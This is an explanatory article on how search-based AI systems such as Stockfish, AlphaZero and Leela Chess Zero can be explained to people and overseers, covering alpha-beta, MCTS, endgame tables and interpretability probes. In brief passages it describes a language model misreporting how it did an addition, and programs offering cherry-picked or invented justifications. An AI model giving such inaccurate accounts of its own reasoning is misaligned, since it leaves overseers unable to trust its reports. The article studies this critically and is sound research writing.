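# Explaining answers that an AI found by search: what people can understand and what overseers should ask for

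## How machines search and what people expect from an explanation

Many AI systems, including route planners and the strongest chess and Go programs, find their answers by search. They generate possible courses of action and compare where those lead. Search can find excellent answers that are still hard to explain to a person who asks why the system chose them. The system may have examined millions of possibilities to make a single choice, and it often scores them with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that estimates how good a position or step is without working it out.

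When a player enters a chess position into Stockfish, a free program that plays far better than any human, it returns a move, a score and a line of play, but it doesn't explain why it chose the move. The line, called the principal variation, is the best play for both sides that the search has found. The score tracks the chance of winning. According to Stockfish's FAQ, a score of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Labels such as "blunder" or "brilliant" on chess websites come from other software, which adds them based on Stockfish's numbers.

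### A search small enough to follow

Suppose a player can choose between two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. A program scores the four resulting positions with its evaluation function, which rates a position without searching further. The positions after A score 3 and 5, and those after B score 2 and 9, where higher is better for the player. These moves, replies and scores make up a small search tree.

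If the player chooses B, the opponent will choose the reply that leads to 2, not the one that leads to 9. Minimax accounts for this by taking the lowest value wherever the opponent moves and the highest wherever the player moves. A is then worth 3 and B is worth 2, so the program plays A. Its principal variation is A followed by the reply that leads to 3.

Plain minimax has to visit every final position (Marsland, 1986, *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*). An average chess position has about 35 moves, so this soon becomes impossible. Alpha-beta pruning gets the same result with less work. It carries two bounds through the search: alpha, the value the player can already be sure of, and beta, the value the opponent can already hold the player to. Once the program has finished with A, alpha is 3. It then turns to B and finds that the first reply is worth 2. The opponent can now hold B to 2 or less,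 whatever the other reply is worth, so B cannot beat A. The program drops B without looking at the other reply, which is worth 9.

It has examined three of the four final positions, which is the fewest possible. By a formula that Marsland takes from Knuth and Moore, the smallest sufficient tree with $W$ moves at each turn and a depth of $D$ turns has $W^{\lceil D/2\rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2\rfloor} - 1$ final positions, or 3 when $W$ and $D$ are both 2.

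So the explanation "I compared all the lines, and A was best" would be false, even though A is the correct choice. The program has established only that B is worth at most 2, not its exact value. If it had happened to examine the 9 before the 2, it would have needed all four values, and the explanation would have been true, but the move would have been the same. A short explanation that holds in both cases is that A guarantees 3, while B allows a reply that holds the player to 2.

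Alpha-beta search discards only moves that provably cannot change the result. Practical chess programs also discard moves that merely look unpromising. Marsland called this practice unreliable in 1986 and advised programmers to avoid it, but Stockfish now depends on it. According to its FAQ, Stockfish considers an average of roughly 1.5 moves per turn in a search 50 turns deep, out of the 20 to 40 that the rules usually allow, and therefore misses some short forced mates that plain minimax would have found. A player who asks "why not this move?" may well be asking about a move that the program discarded by a rule of thumb and never worked out.

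### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs, and some of the strongest chess programs, search differently. The best-known design is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its neural network, which takes in a position and produces a policy and a value. The policy gives each possible move a probability, in effect a guess at which moves deserve attention. The value is a single number that estimates the result of the game. Some other programs use a separate policy network and value network instead of a single combined one.

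Monte Carlo tree search uses this network to grow a search tree one position at a time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each round into four phases. In selection, the program moves down the existing tree from the current position, using a formula to choose each move. In expansion, it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree and adds it. In evaluation, the network estimates the new position's value. In backup, the program uses that value to update the average value of every move on the path and adds one to each move's visit count. AlphaZero ran 800 rounds for each move of its training games.

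The formula in the selection phase decides where the effort goes. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the version used in the Go program KataGo. At each position the program picks the move $c$ with the highest

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after move $c$. $P(c)$ is the prior, the probability that the policy gave the move before any search. $N(c)$ counts earlier visits to the move, and the sum runs over all available moves. The first term favours moves that have led to high-value positions. The second favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits accumulate.

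As a made-up example, move X has an average value of 0.50, a prior of 0.2 and 10 visits, while move Y has an average of 0.40, a prior of 0.6 and 5 visits. The formula gives X about 0.58 and Y about 0.83, so the search visits Y next. If Y's average stays at 0.40, the search keeps visiting Y until Y has 16 visits. X then scores slightly higher (0.602 against 0.598), so the search returns to X.

When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits. In the example, a search that stopped at the moment of turning back would play Y, which has 16 visits to X's 10, although X has the better average. In longer searches, the move with the most visits usually has the best average too. But it may be wrong to say that this kind of program "chose the move with the highest score", and the policy's first guess can affect the outcome considerably.

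Averaging can also lead a search to the wrong move. In the small tree above, a search that visited all four replies equally often would prefer B, because B would average 5.5 and A only 4. B's average falls towards 2 only as the selection rule, which picks the opponent's replies from the opponent's side, sends more visits to the strong reply. The paper on MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), notes that the method converges to the minimax value in games of this kind, but only in the limit. Silver and colleagues still see an advantage in averaging, because the network's errors tend to cancel out across many positions, whereas minimax carries the largest error to the top of the tree. For an explanation, convergence only in the limit means that the choice of move can depend on when the search stopped. The choice can also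 depend on the run, since Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, observe that two runs on the same problem may build different trees and settle on different moves.

### What a learned heuristic leaves behind

Explicit search leaves a record that a person can, in principle, replay. If the program rejected B because of one strong reply, somebody can play that reply on the board and check it. A learned heuristic gives only a number, which the network produces through a long calculation over trained weights, so there is no line of play to replay.

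Some earlier heuristics were easier to understand. Silver and colleagues describe how the 2016 version of Stockfish scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had chosen and named, such as pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces. A person could therefore see why it gave a position a particular score. Today's Stockfish uses a neural network to score positions. AlphaZero never had named features. Training moved its policy towards the visit counts of its own searches and its value towards the results of its own games. One might think of the policy as a summary of earlier searches that doesn't preserve the lines they explored.

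How much an answer depends on the record and how much on the heuristic varies widely between programs. In their 2017 match, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games. AlphaZero could examine so few positions because its network was so good at selecting them, which also means that more of the explanation lies inside the network. The network itself may also do something like search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, where earlier researchers had found learned look-ahead, which is computation about future moves that a network learns in training and does without a search program around it.

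### What people expect

None of this resembles the explanations people give one another. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on everyday explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and argued that designers of AI systems had mostly relied on their own intuitions instead of this research.

Everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another that they expected, even when they don't mention the alternative. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling that alternative the foil. In Miller's example, somebody asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, a chess player who asks why a program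 played move A rather than move B learns little from hearing that A develops a piece if B develops one too. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, argue that not every why-question has a foil, because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes. But when somebody asks about a program's move because it surprised them, the contrastive reading is surely the natural one.

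Everyday explanations are also selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event; they pick one or two causes out of very many and treat those as the explanation. The foil narrows the choice, because an answer need only cover what differs between the two cases. Miller adds that statistics satisfy people less than causes do, so a program that can report only that most of its visits went to one move may not satisfy them. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) likewise starts from the premise that end users struggle with raw tree statistics.

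When people want an action explained, they expect reasons. Miller draws on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain intentional acts by the beliefs and desires that the person acted on. People also see nonhuman things in this way. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched a film of two triangles and a circle moving about described the shapes as having intentions and emotions.

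In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues had 54 people explain what a car did in 14 driving scenarios, and 382 others rate the explanations. Raters judged explanations by purpose significantly better than counterfactual ones, and participants referred to mental states as readily for self-driving cars as for human drivers. The ratings count against one kind of what-if, in which people describe changes to the scenario that would have made the car act differently. People may still want contrasts between actions, since the purpose task included one: participants explained why the car took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal".

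Only some of a search program's moves have the kind of reason people expect. "It moved the rook to stop a mate in two" is accurate if the search found the mate and the program chose the move because of it. If the program chose the move because the policy gave it a high probability and its average value stayed high during the search, there may be no such reason, and a fluent explainer may invent one.

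### Four properties and two kinds of explanation

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer, and intelligible if its intended reader can follow and use it. It is complete if it includes everything the answer depended on. It is useful for prediction if it lets the reader predict what the system will do with new inputs. Researchers call this last property simulatability, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces the work on it.

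The explanation "A guarantees 3, and B has a reply that holds you to 2" is faithful to the small search above and easy to follow. It is far from complete because it leaves out where the 3 and the 2 came from, so it doesn't help anyone predict the program's move in the next position. A full log of a large search, including the network's weights, would be faithful and complete but unreadable.

"I compared all the lines" has the opposite problem, since it is easy to understand but untrue. Similarly, a language model said it had added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school when it had used another. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is, and argues that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when legal consequences depend on it.

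Detail and confidence do not make an explanation useful for prediction either. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained language models to explain their own behaviour. Other models then used the explanations to predict how that behaviour would change with the input. The explanations helped the weaker predictors and misled the stronger ones, because they made specific claims that were often wrong. An explanation can also be useful for prediction without being faithful to how a program works. "It nearly always recaptures" might predict many moves of a program that contains no such rule. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions a different view, on which usefulness for prediction is a special case of faithfulness, with people or language models as the judges.

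An ambiguity in the word "why" underlies these properties. A process explanation describes how the system arrived at its answer. An answer explanation gives reasons why the answer is good, whether or not the system used them; Miller calls this a justification. "The program examined three positions and dropped B after one reply" is a process explanation. "The opponent can hold the player to 2 after B, but to no less than 3 after A" is an answer explanation, and it would be correct even if the program had picked A by tossing a coin.

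## Deciding what the explanation must account for, and how long it must be

Suppose a delivery firm's route planner sends every van over an old bridge, and the manager, who expected the motorway, asks why. The developers could give three true replies. In an answer explanation, they would say that the bridge route is ten minutes shorter this morning, which the manager can check against a traffic map. In a process explanation, they would say that the planner never worked out the motorway route because a heuristic rated the motorway as slow. They could also explain where the heuristic came from by saying that they trained it on last year's journeys, when roadworks had closed half the motorway's lanes.

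Which explanation the manager should ask for depends on the decision. The answer explanation is enough for sending out this morning's vans, and the manager can check it without knowing how the planner works. It isn't enough for deciding whether to rely on the planner all year, since the planner may discard the motorway again on a day when the motorway is faster. An account of where the heuristic came from is most useful to whoever can retrain it. Developers can often give this account even when nobody can interpret the heuristic's weights, because they know what they trained it on. But it only lets people guess what the heuristic did in a particular case.

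### A belief that no line of code states

A question about process can have several plausible answers, depending on how closely one looks at the machinery. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example in a review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998) quotes. The designer of a chess program had said of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program amounted to "I should get my queen out early", and the habit emerged from computations about other things.

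Dennett's wider view supports calling the remark true. He held that people can predict a chess program by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them, an approach he named the intentional stance. No opponent could instead work out the program's next move from its code during a game. If talk of beliefs is the only practical way to predict the machine, and the predictions are correct, that seems enough to make the remark true.

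Fodor would have needed something more, because his theory was that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations in the head, so a belief that plays a part in reasoning has to be present there explicitly. Dennett's example is awkward for this theory because, as Fodor pointed out, the program seems to act on the belief and doesn't merely have a tendency to form it. The standard reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates a program's data from its rules. The program must represent the board and the pieces explicitly because it manipulates them, but its designers can build in a rule for manipulating them without writing the rule out as a sentence. On this reply, "get the queen out early" is at most an unwritten rule, and perhaps only a side effect of several other rules.

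An overseer can test the remark without settling the philosophical question, by checking what it implies in an unusual case. Suppose the program's evaluation function awards points for every square its pieces attack. A queen in the open attacks many squares, so the program brings it out early in most games. In a position where moving the queen out would block two bishops and lower the total, someone relying on the remark would still expect a queen move, but the program would play something else. The remark is a fine summary of the program's usual behaviour, but it would be a mistake to accept it as a report of how the program chose a particular move.

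The same issue arises for current AI systems. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) separates behavioural interpretability, which works from a system's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which works from its internal mechanisms. The designer's remark about the queen was behavioural. Chalmers argues that people will need to describe AI systems in terms of something like beliefs and goals, because a list of active concepts leaves out too much. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, an active concept of "war" doesn't show whether the system represents a war as having broken out or has war as its goal.

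Chalmers proposes looser versions of these notions to avoid the dispute about whether machines have minds. Under them, even a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees. The chess program could have an early queen as its goal in this sense, whether or not it thinks, but we would still need to find out whether the early queen is a goal or a by-product. In the 1970s, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis differed over what evidence an interpreter may use in such a case. Davidson's interpreter had to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, while Lewis's could use every physical fact about the person. An overseer who sees only a system's answers is in the position of Davidson's interpreter, and a developer who has the weights is closer to Lewis's.

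### The length of a complete justification

An answer explanation avoids these problems because it involves no claim about the machine, but it can be very long. For example, the strongest claim for a chess move is that it wins by force. Proving this requires one good move for the winner at each turn and an answer to every reply the loser could make, since any omitted reply might save the loser.

If a chess player has 35 legal moves at every turn, a proof of mate in two needs a first move and a mating move against each of the 35 replies, so it has 35 lines. A proof of mate in three has $35^2$, or 1,225. A win ten half-moves deep, where a half-move is one player's turn, includes five replies by the loser, so its proof has $35^5$, or 52,521,875, lines. Reading them all at one line a second, day and night, would take about twenty months.

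Most moves don't win by force, and proving the exact value of a position takes more work than proving a forced win. A program must show that the player can get at least that value, which takes one move for the player and every reply by the opponent, or $35^5$ final positions. It must also show that the opponent can hold the player to that value, which takes every move by the player and one reply to each, or another $35^5$. The two sets share only the final position of the principal variation, so the total is 105,043,749, Knuth and Moore's minimum for alpha-beta search. In the previous section's small tree, the same calculation gave 2 + 2 − 1, or 3. A proof of a forced win needs only the first set, because no result is better than a win.

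| What one has to establish, ten half-moves deep | Final positions |
|---|---|
| The player can force a win | 52,521,875 |
| The position's exact value, by alpha-beta at its best | 105,043,749 |
| The position's exact value, by plain minimax | about 2,760,000,000,000,000 |

Real programs come fairly close to the alpha-beta minimum. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) found that three tournament programs, for chess, Othello and checkers, each searched within a small factor of the minimum as it is usually calculated. The record of a chess search is therefore long mainly because chess offers so many replies. Checkers averages about three moves per turn, and at that rate a forced win ten half-moves deep would take only $3^5$, or 243, lines, which a patient reader could get through.

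### What makes a justification shorter

Forcing moves shorten the explanation most directly, because a player in check usually has few legal replies. If the loser had only two at each turn, the ten-half-move win would need 32 lines instead of 52 million. A person can therefore follow a combination of checks and captures to the end. *Experimental and theoretical validation of a new search algorithm*, a thesis on a machine built to solve deep chess combinations, describes an early system that extracted causal motivations for moves from the game tree and turned them into readable explanations.

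The line a program finds may not be the easiest to explain. Plaat and colleagues point out that most programs stop searching once they have one adequate refutation of a move, even if another would take a much smaller tree. A program might refute a blunder by slowly building up a small positional advantage when a series of checks would have won the queen. Someone who owes a process explanation has to report the slow refutation, but someone who owes only an answer explanation can look for the checks instead. However, finding the smallest justification is infeasible beyond small depths, because different parts of the tree share positions, so a choice that shrinks one part can enlarge another by more.

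Counting each repeated position only once also shrinks the tree, since the moves A, B and C often lead to the same position as C, B and A. Plaat and colleagues found that this reduced the minimal chess tree by a factor of four at nine half-moves, and the minimal checkers tree by a factor of nine at fifteen. A fourfold reduction is useful to a programmer but doesn't help a reader much, since about 13 million of the 52 million lines would remain.

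A general rule can shorten an explanation far more. Suppose White has a king on e4 and a pawn on e3, and Black has only a king, on e6. The kings face each other with one empty square between them. If Black has to move, the black king must step aside, the white king advances past it, and White eventually gets a new queen. If White has to move, Black can keep blocking the white king and draw. Chess players say that the side that does not have to move "has the opposition". One sentence about whose turn it is replaces a tree of moves that continues through the pawn's promotion to checkmate.

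The rule has exceptions. A pawn on the edge of the board usually only draws, and a white king that has already reached the sixth rank in front of its pawn wins no matter who is to move. Somebody also had to work through the variations to establish the rule, and a reader who doesn't accept it will want to see them. How long the explanation must be therefore depends on the reader. A grandmaster will accept "White has the opposition" without further argument, while a beginner needs to see at least a few of the variations behind it.

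### Endgame tables and the human window

When few pieces remain, a program can play without searching during the game. Beforehand, it works backwards from every possible checkmate and stores the result for every arrangement of those pieces in an endgame table. A program with a complete table plays perfectly. In 1977, M. R. B. Clarke reported a table for king and pawn against king, with 98,304 entries. People already had a few rules for that ending, such as the opposition. Tables for harder endings have given people much less that they can use.

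The computer scientist Donald Michie saw this at a congress in Toronto in 1977. Van Emden and Vellino quote his account in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed a table of about four million entries for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. The queen's side wins from nearly every starting position, and masters can ordinarily win it against any human opponent. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to win it against the table's defence. They then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but neither the program nor Thompson could supply any, because the table contained only moves.

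Michie distinguished programs that people can understand from programs that people can carry out. A program that contains only the rules of chess and an instruction to search to the end is easy to understand, but nobody could carry it out by hand. With a table, someone could look up the right move as if in a printed telephone directory, but the entry wouldn't show what the move is for. Programs between these extremes use some memory and some calculation. For instance, they might recognise a type of position, set a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge, and search only far enough to reach that goal. Michie's "human window" is the part of this range where people can both understand a program and carry it out. He thought designers should find out whether a task has such a window and, if it does, build the program to fit inside it.

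His concern was oversight, and van Emden and Vellino retell a case from the Hoogovens steel company in the 1970s. The company put a computer in charge of a rolling mill, where each set of rollers must run faster than the one before and a stoppage is extremely costly. Performance still fell short, so the company kept human operators to watch the computer and override it if something seemed about to go wrong. The operators couldn't make sense of what the mill was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was running it more accurately than they could, and once they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they were needed.

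Michie later tested how much an expert could learn from a table. Thompson had computed the ending of two bishops against a knight in 1983 and shown that the bishops generally win, if one ignores the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that John Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending and then took a test on it. He didn't master all of it, but he achieved "at least partial mastery". The test covered only one person and one ending, though it would be hard to find a better-qualified student.

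They then turned to two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three answered, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed the poor response to awe at the problem, but the other grandmasters may have had different reasons for not replying.

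Researchers have since found far longer wins. A set of seven-piece tables from 2012, the Lomonosov tables, contains a forced mate in 549 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. By 2022 Marc Bourzutschky had found an eight-piece position in which White needs 584 moves. The two figures measure different things, as *Eight-piece tablebases* explains. The 549 moves lead to mate, whereas the 584 lead either to mate or to a capture or similar step that reaches a simpler won ending, so mate may take even longer. Lichess' *Op1* announced the public release of part of the eight-piece data, 63 tebibytes in all, which players can consult from the site's ordinary analysis board.

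Even if the loser had only two replies at each turn, a full tree for the mate in 549 would have $2^{548}$ lines, a 165-digit number. The table is far smaller because it stores each position once. It fully justifies every move it gives, and a program can check it entry by entry, but no reader learns how to play the ending from it.

### When nobody has found a short rule

The failures so far don't establish that these endings have no short explanation. In one sense a short explanation certainly exists, since the rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine every entry in every table. But people want a rule that is both short to state and quick to apply, and there are a great many candidates.

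Suppose a researcher lists 100 yes-or-no features of a position, such as whether the weaker king stands on the edge of the board. A single test that checks five of them can take about 2.4 billion forms, and a useful rule may have to combine several such tests. If the researcher tries them all by computer and none fits, the rule may depend on a feature that isn't on the list. Somebody who had never thought of the opposition, for example, would think the king-and-pawn ending much more complicated than it is.

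Experts' inability to state a rule doesn't settle whether one exists, either. Michie and Hayes-Michie observe that experts are confident they can describe the rules they work by, but that this confidence is mostly ill founded. Experts usually teach apprentices through well-chosen examples. Roycroft may therefore have learned more about two bishops against a knight than he could have written down. The same report describes programs that derive rules from an expert's examples, and says these rules greatly helped users understand their own subject. In some endings with two knights, analysis of the mating patterns has yielded rules that identify the possible wins without any search.

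One can prove that no exact rule exists for a fixed set of features. If two positions agree on all 100 features, but one is a win and the other a draw, no rule built from those features can be exact. The proof covers only those features, and adding another could make an exact rule possible. So when a developer says that nobody can explain a system's answer, an overseer can reasonably ask which concepts the developer tried, for what kind of reader, and whether a rule with a few exceptions would have been acceptable.

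### Whether a program can show its judgement

AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues against demanding that all good reasoning be open to inspection, using the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind Go program that came before AlphaZero. People could replay lines from AlphaGo's search tree, but not its network's judgement of how promising a position was. Kulveit compares that judgement to a feeling built up over an enormous number of earlier games. AlphaGo could therefore present some of its reasoning, but not the network's judgement, which was the most important part.

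Kulveit adds that a programmer could easily make AlphaGo pick out a few lines of play that agree with the network's verdict and offer them as the explanation. People might find them convincing but would understand the verdict only superficially. He thinks human experts often do something similar. They reach a conclusion by trained intuition, build an argument for it afterwards, and keep the conclusion when somebody refutes the argument, because it never rested on the argument. If so, a strong demand for reasons would produce more such arguments. It could also produce worse decisions, since a Go master who played only the moves he could best justify would become a much weaker player.

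Kulveit's alternative is for experts to say openly that they are relying on intuition and to describe the experience behind it, such as having played Go at national level. For a machine, this would mean reporting where the heuristic came from and how well it has worked, instead of explaining the process. One of his readers worried that people would then cite their record when asked for reasons, and their reasons when asked about a poor record. An overseer can guard against this by deciding beforehand whether the record or the reasons will count.

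Other readers disputed the contrast between tree and network. One objection was that both are far too big to read, since the tree is a huge list of positions and the network is a huge list of sums. The reply was that a tree breaks up into sequences a person can follow, and a program can prune it to a readable size, but nobody can do this with the network's arithmetic.

That answer seems right but incomplete. Pruning a search to one move for the winner and every reply for the loser still leaves a proof, but that proof may have 52 million lines. Cutting further means dropping some of the loser's replies, so the reader has to trust that none of them mattered. Most of AlphaGo's lines also ended well before the game did, in positions that its network had rated. A pruned tree, like any display of chosen lines, shows where the search relied on the network's ratings but doesn't explain them.

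A chess player among the readers offered a more practical approach. When a recommended move makes no sense to him, he tries his own move against the program and sees what goes wrong. AlphaGo could likewise prompt the user for an alternative move and play on from there. This fits the structure of a proof fairly well, because the user supplies the loser's replies and the program supplies the winner's moves. In a win ten half-moves deep, the user makes five choices and sees a single line out of 52,521,875. But because the user chose the replies, the program could not select a line that made its verdict look better than it was. However, the user may not find the reply that would expose a mistake. A second strong system could look for it for the user, which is the idea behind debate between two systems.

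The chess player conceded that this takes much more computation than simply playing well, and that each answer tends to raise another question. The program shows only that one move does better than another, so the user still has to work out which concept he was missing. Another reader thought the method would be slower in Go, where a hundred moves may pass before anyone can see why a move was good, and where a two-point gain is large but hard to see on the board. KataGo helps a little because it estimates the score in points as well as the chance of winning. Berliner and Day had tried much the same method in Toronto. They could play any move against Thompson's table and see its best reply, but after many attempts they still had to ask what the ideas behind the defence were.

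## Finding out whether a neural network searches

Anyone who reads Stockfish's code can see that the program searches. But a neural network's code specifies only layers of arithmetic, which might compute several moves ahead or might just respond to patterns in the current position. Explaining the network's answers requires finding out which it does, because an explanation that refers to the network's plans would be false if it doesn't plan.

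*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6. Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. "White gives up the knight so that the rook can mate" is a good answer explanation no matter how the move was chosen. It is a true process explanation only if some computation about the rook's move helped to select the knight's move. A network might instead have learned that knight moves close to the enemy king often win. Both kinds of network would play the knight to g6 here. But if a white pawn on f4 blocked the rook, a network that looks ahead should stop recommending the sacrifice, while one that relies on the pattern might still play it.

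People also use "it planned this" for claims of different strength. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and selecting the best. On these definitions, a network that works out a single course of action and follows it has a plan but doesn't search. Learned look-ahead can be a still weaker claim, since a network has it if it computes even one future move and uses the result.

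### Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network alone, without the search program. This network makes a single pass through 15 layers for each position, and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer, like today's language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a word. Each layer produces a separate list of numbers for each square, so researchers can look for the squares where the network stores information about a future move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that this information would be stored on the square where the piece will land.

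The researchers tested this with activation patching, copying internal activity from one run of a network into another. For the knight puzzle, they would make a second board with one small change, such as an added or missing piece, that alters the best move. They would run the network on both boards, then run it on the original again while replacing the numbers for a single square at one layer with those from the altered board. If the probability of the knight move fell sharply, that square held something the choice depended on. To keep simple patterns out of the result, they picked changes that had a large effect on Leela's choice but little effect on the choice of a smaller, weaker version of it.

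Overwriting the landing square of the player's next move, h4 in the puzzle, in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so this is like a fall from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the player's two moves, overwriting even the most damaging one lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The altered square mattered most in early layers, h4 became important in the middle layers, and g6, where the knight lands, mattered most in the late ones.

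Something must therefore carry information from h4 to g6. In a transformer, attention heads move information between squares. Each head has a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, that sets how much information passes between them. Researchers can switch off a head, or a single weight in it, by setting it to zero. Jenner and colleagues did this to one weight in L12H12, a head in the twelfth layer, choosing the weight from h4 to g6 in this puzzle and the matching weight in others. In over 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5. A fall of 1.5 would take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. In most puzzles, though, zeroing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so it can't be the only route.

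Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads, out of 360, whose weights resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could help compute what it would attack from there. In puzzles whose winning line continued after such a move, they blocked the information flowing out of the landing square in the heads for the piece that moved. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is hard to explain by a pattern on the current board, because the piece isn't on the landing square yet.

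Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that predicts one chosen piece of information from the network's activity. Given the square where the player's first move lands, the probe predicted where the player's next move, two turns later, would land. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe's accuracy came at least partly from what Leela had learned in training.

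The 92% applies to carefully selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, and dropped those that the weaker network could solve. They also dropped those that Leela got wrong, because there was no reason to expect Leela to represent the best line in those puzzles. About 22,500 remained. So the figure doesn't mean that Leela looks two turns ahead in 92% of all positions, and an overseer can't use it to conclude that a quiet opening move came from look-ahead. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47% before the selection. The results were weaker in the puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere.

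### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the study to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. Probes could still find the seventh move's landing square more often than in a random network, but their accuracy was low, and seven moves seemed to be near the limit. The head L12H12 also responded to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it arose in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. A collection of unrelated patterns would be unlikely to repeat in this way.

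However, Leela used different parts of its network for different puzzles. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first landing square and the player then moved elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head stood out. L12H12 was also more active when mate was near, and another head, L12H17, when it wasn't. An account of how Leela finds a mating sacrifice may therefore be wrong about how it finds a quiet win of material.

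A person explaining the knight sacrifice would naturally say "the pawn has to take, and then the rook mates", but there is less evidence that the network's choice depends on the pawn's reply than on the rook's mate. Probes could find the opponent's moves in the network. But when the reply landed on a square of its own, overwriting that square had little direct effect on the choice in any of Cruz's groups of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter. Patching may also miss information that the network spreads over many places.

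Jenner and colleagues had followed one line of play at a time, without testing whether Leela compares lines. Cruz looked at 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which the network gave about equal probabilities. Disrupting the square of B's follow-up move often made the network more likely to play A, and disrupting the square of A's follow-up often made it more likely to play B. Part of this effect is automatic, because the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability must raise another's. But the experiment suggests that each first move's probability depends on where its own line leads, which comes close to search on a small scale. It involved only two lines, each three moves long, in positions chosen for having two good options.

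Cruz concedes that these methods can't settle whether the network truly plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way. That question matters less for explaining a move than it seems to. Researchers can disturb h4 to test the claim that the rook's move there helped the network choose the knight move. But the claim that the network weighed up its other moves and rejected them goes well beyond what these experiments found.

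### A solution that does not reach the output

A network may work out the right move and still play another one. Sandmann and colleagues found this in Leela using the logit lens, a method that reads a provisional answer at each layer. It leaves out everything the later layers would add and sends the activity so far straight to the part of the network that produces the move probabilities. The result is the move the network would play if it stopped at that layer. In one puzzle, the provisional choice changed from queen moves to greedy captures, then to checks, then to a slow rook move. The winning knight sacrifice became the network's choice only in the final output.

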